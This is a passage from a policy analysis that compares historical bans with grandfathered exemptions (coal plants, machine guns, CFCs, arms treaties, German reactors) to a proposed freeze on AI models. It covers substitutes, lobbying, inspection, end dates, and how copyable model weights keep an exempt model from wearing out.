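| Case | Substitute for the restricted thing | Profit from exempt stock | Inspection | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plants | Cleaner plants, later cheap gas | High | Easy to find the plants, hard to judge repairs | None |
| Machine guns | Semi-automatic guns | High, but only on resale | Good for registered guns, poor for conversion parts | None |
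| CFCs | New chemicals with better margins | Low | Few factories, and measurable in the air | For production, not for equipment |
| Battleships | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | None | Easy to count, harder to weigh | The limits expired |
| Missile launchers | More warheads per missile | None | Satellites could count silos | The limits expired |
| German reactors | Coal, gas, wind and solar | High | Easy | The exemption expired |

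**Substitutes** helped a ban most when the companies that had to give something up could also sell the replacement, as DuPont could. The owners of old coal plants could have built new ones, but they earned more by keeping the old ones running. In the arms treaties, substitutes weakened the limits, because each side could use cruisers or extra warheads to get what the limits were supposed to deny it. Developers could weaken an AI ban in the same way by using scaffolding or large teams of permitted agents in place of a better model.

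Profit from exempt stock is not a very reliable guide to how its owners will respond to a ban. Utilities made money from exempt coal plants and fought to protect the exemption. Gun owners made money from exempt machine guns, but their lobby wants the freeze repealed. The difference may be that utilities had little wish to build new coal plants with scrubbers, while gun enthusiasts and manufacturers want new machine guns. AI developers also want to build what the ban would forbid. If that comparison is right, they would press for repeal as the gun lobby does, and in the meantime they would stretch the exemption as the utilities did.

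Inspections caught a lot of cheating, but many of the problems came from conduct that was legal or open to dispute. Inspectors could not have stopped the cruiser race or the extra warheads, because the treaties allowed both. Utilities replaced boiler parts openly and argued over how the work should be classified. Legislators who freeze AI models would need to think as hard about what to measure as about how to detect violations, because a count of models, like a count of launchers, could stay accurate for years while the thing it was meant to limit kept growing.

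**End dates** closed the exemption in Germany but lifted the restrictions in the arms treaties. The German dates held to within four months once Parliament had written them into law, while both arms treaties' dates were eventually followed by more weapons. Coal plants and machine guns had neither kind of end date, and their owners are still arguing about them decades later. An exemption for AI models would follow the German example if it expired by default. MIRI's draft has no such date for old models, although Scher and colleagues would let members change its training limits after it takes effect. Members of the Montreal Protocol used a similar power mostly to tighten their treaty, but they were responding to better substitutes and worsening news about the ozone layer. Members of an AI treaty might hear only that old models had caused no disaster, and loosen the limits.

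### Software does not wear out

In all these cases, the exempt stock shrank with age. Bialek and colleagues estimate that coal boilers in their data retired at an average of roughly 1.8% a year. Machine guns disappear more slowly. A dealer whom Davies interviewed thought civilians had 250,000 of them in 1986. If he was right, ATF's 2016 count implies a loss of about 1.2% a year, though this figure is rough because the two numbers come from different sources. AmmoLand (2026) points out that every gun that wears out or is destroyed permanently shrinks the registry.

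Model weights don't decay, and when their hardware wears out, the owner can copy them to new chips for almost nothing and get exactly the same model. A legislator who exempted coal plants could at least hope that the plants would wear out, even if it took far longer than Senator Baker thought. A model only becomes less useful as its knowledge goes out of date and better permitted software replaces it. That could take a long time if the ban prevents anyone from building a better general model.

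Copying also makes a single security failure more serious. Licensed gun businesses reported 59 machine guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, and each theft put one more gun in criminal hands. One theft of a model's weights could supply any number of users, and the owner would still have the original. Copying also means that the Washington Treaty's method of breaking up ships in public would work less well for models. A navy that scrapped a battleship no longer had it, and its rivals could inspect the wreckage, but a developer could delete a model in public and still keep a copy.

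The most direct remedy would be to limit the scale at which an exempt model may run. An exempt boiler could run 800 extra hours a year, but no boiler can run more than 8,760 hours a year. A popular model has no such limit, because its developer can keep buying or renting chips to run it. If legislators want the exemption to stay roughly its original size, they would have to cap the number of chips that serve exempt models and lower the cap each year, as the Montreal timetable did with CFCs.
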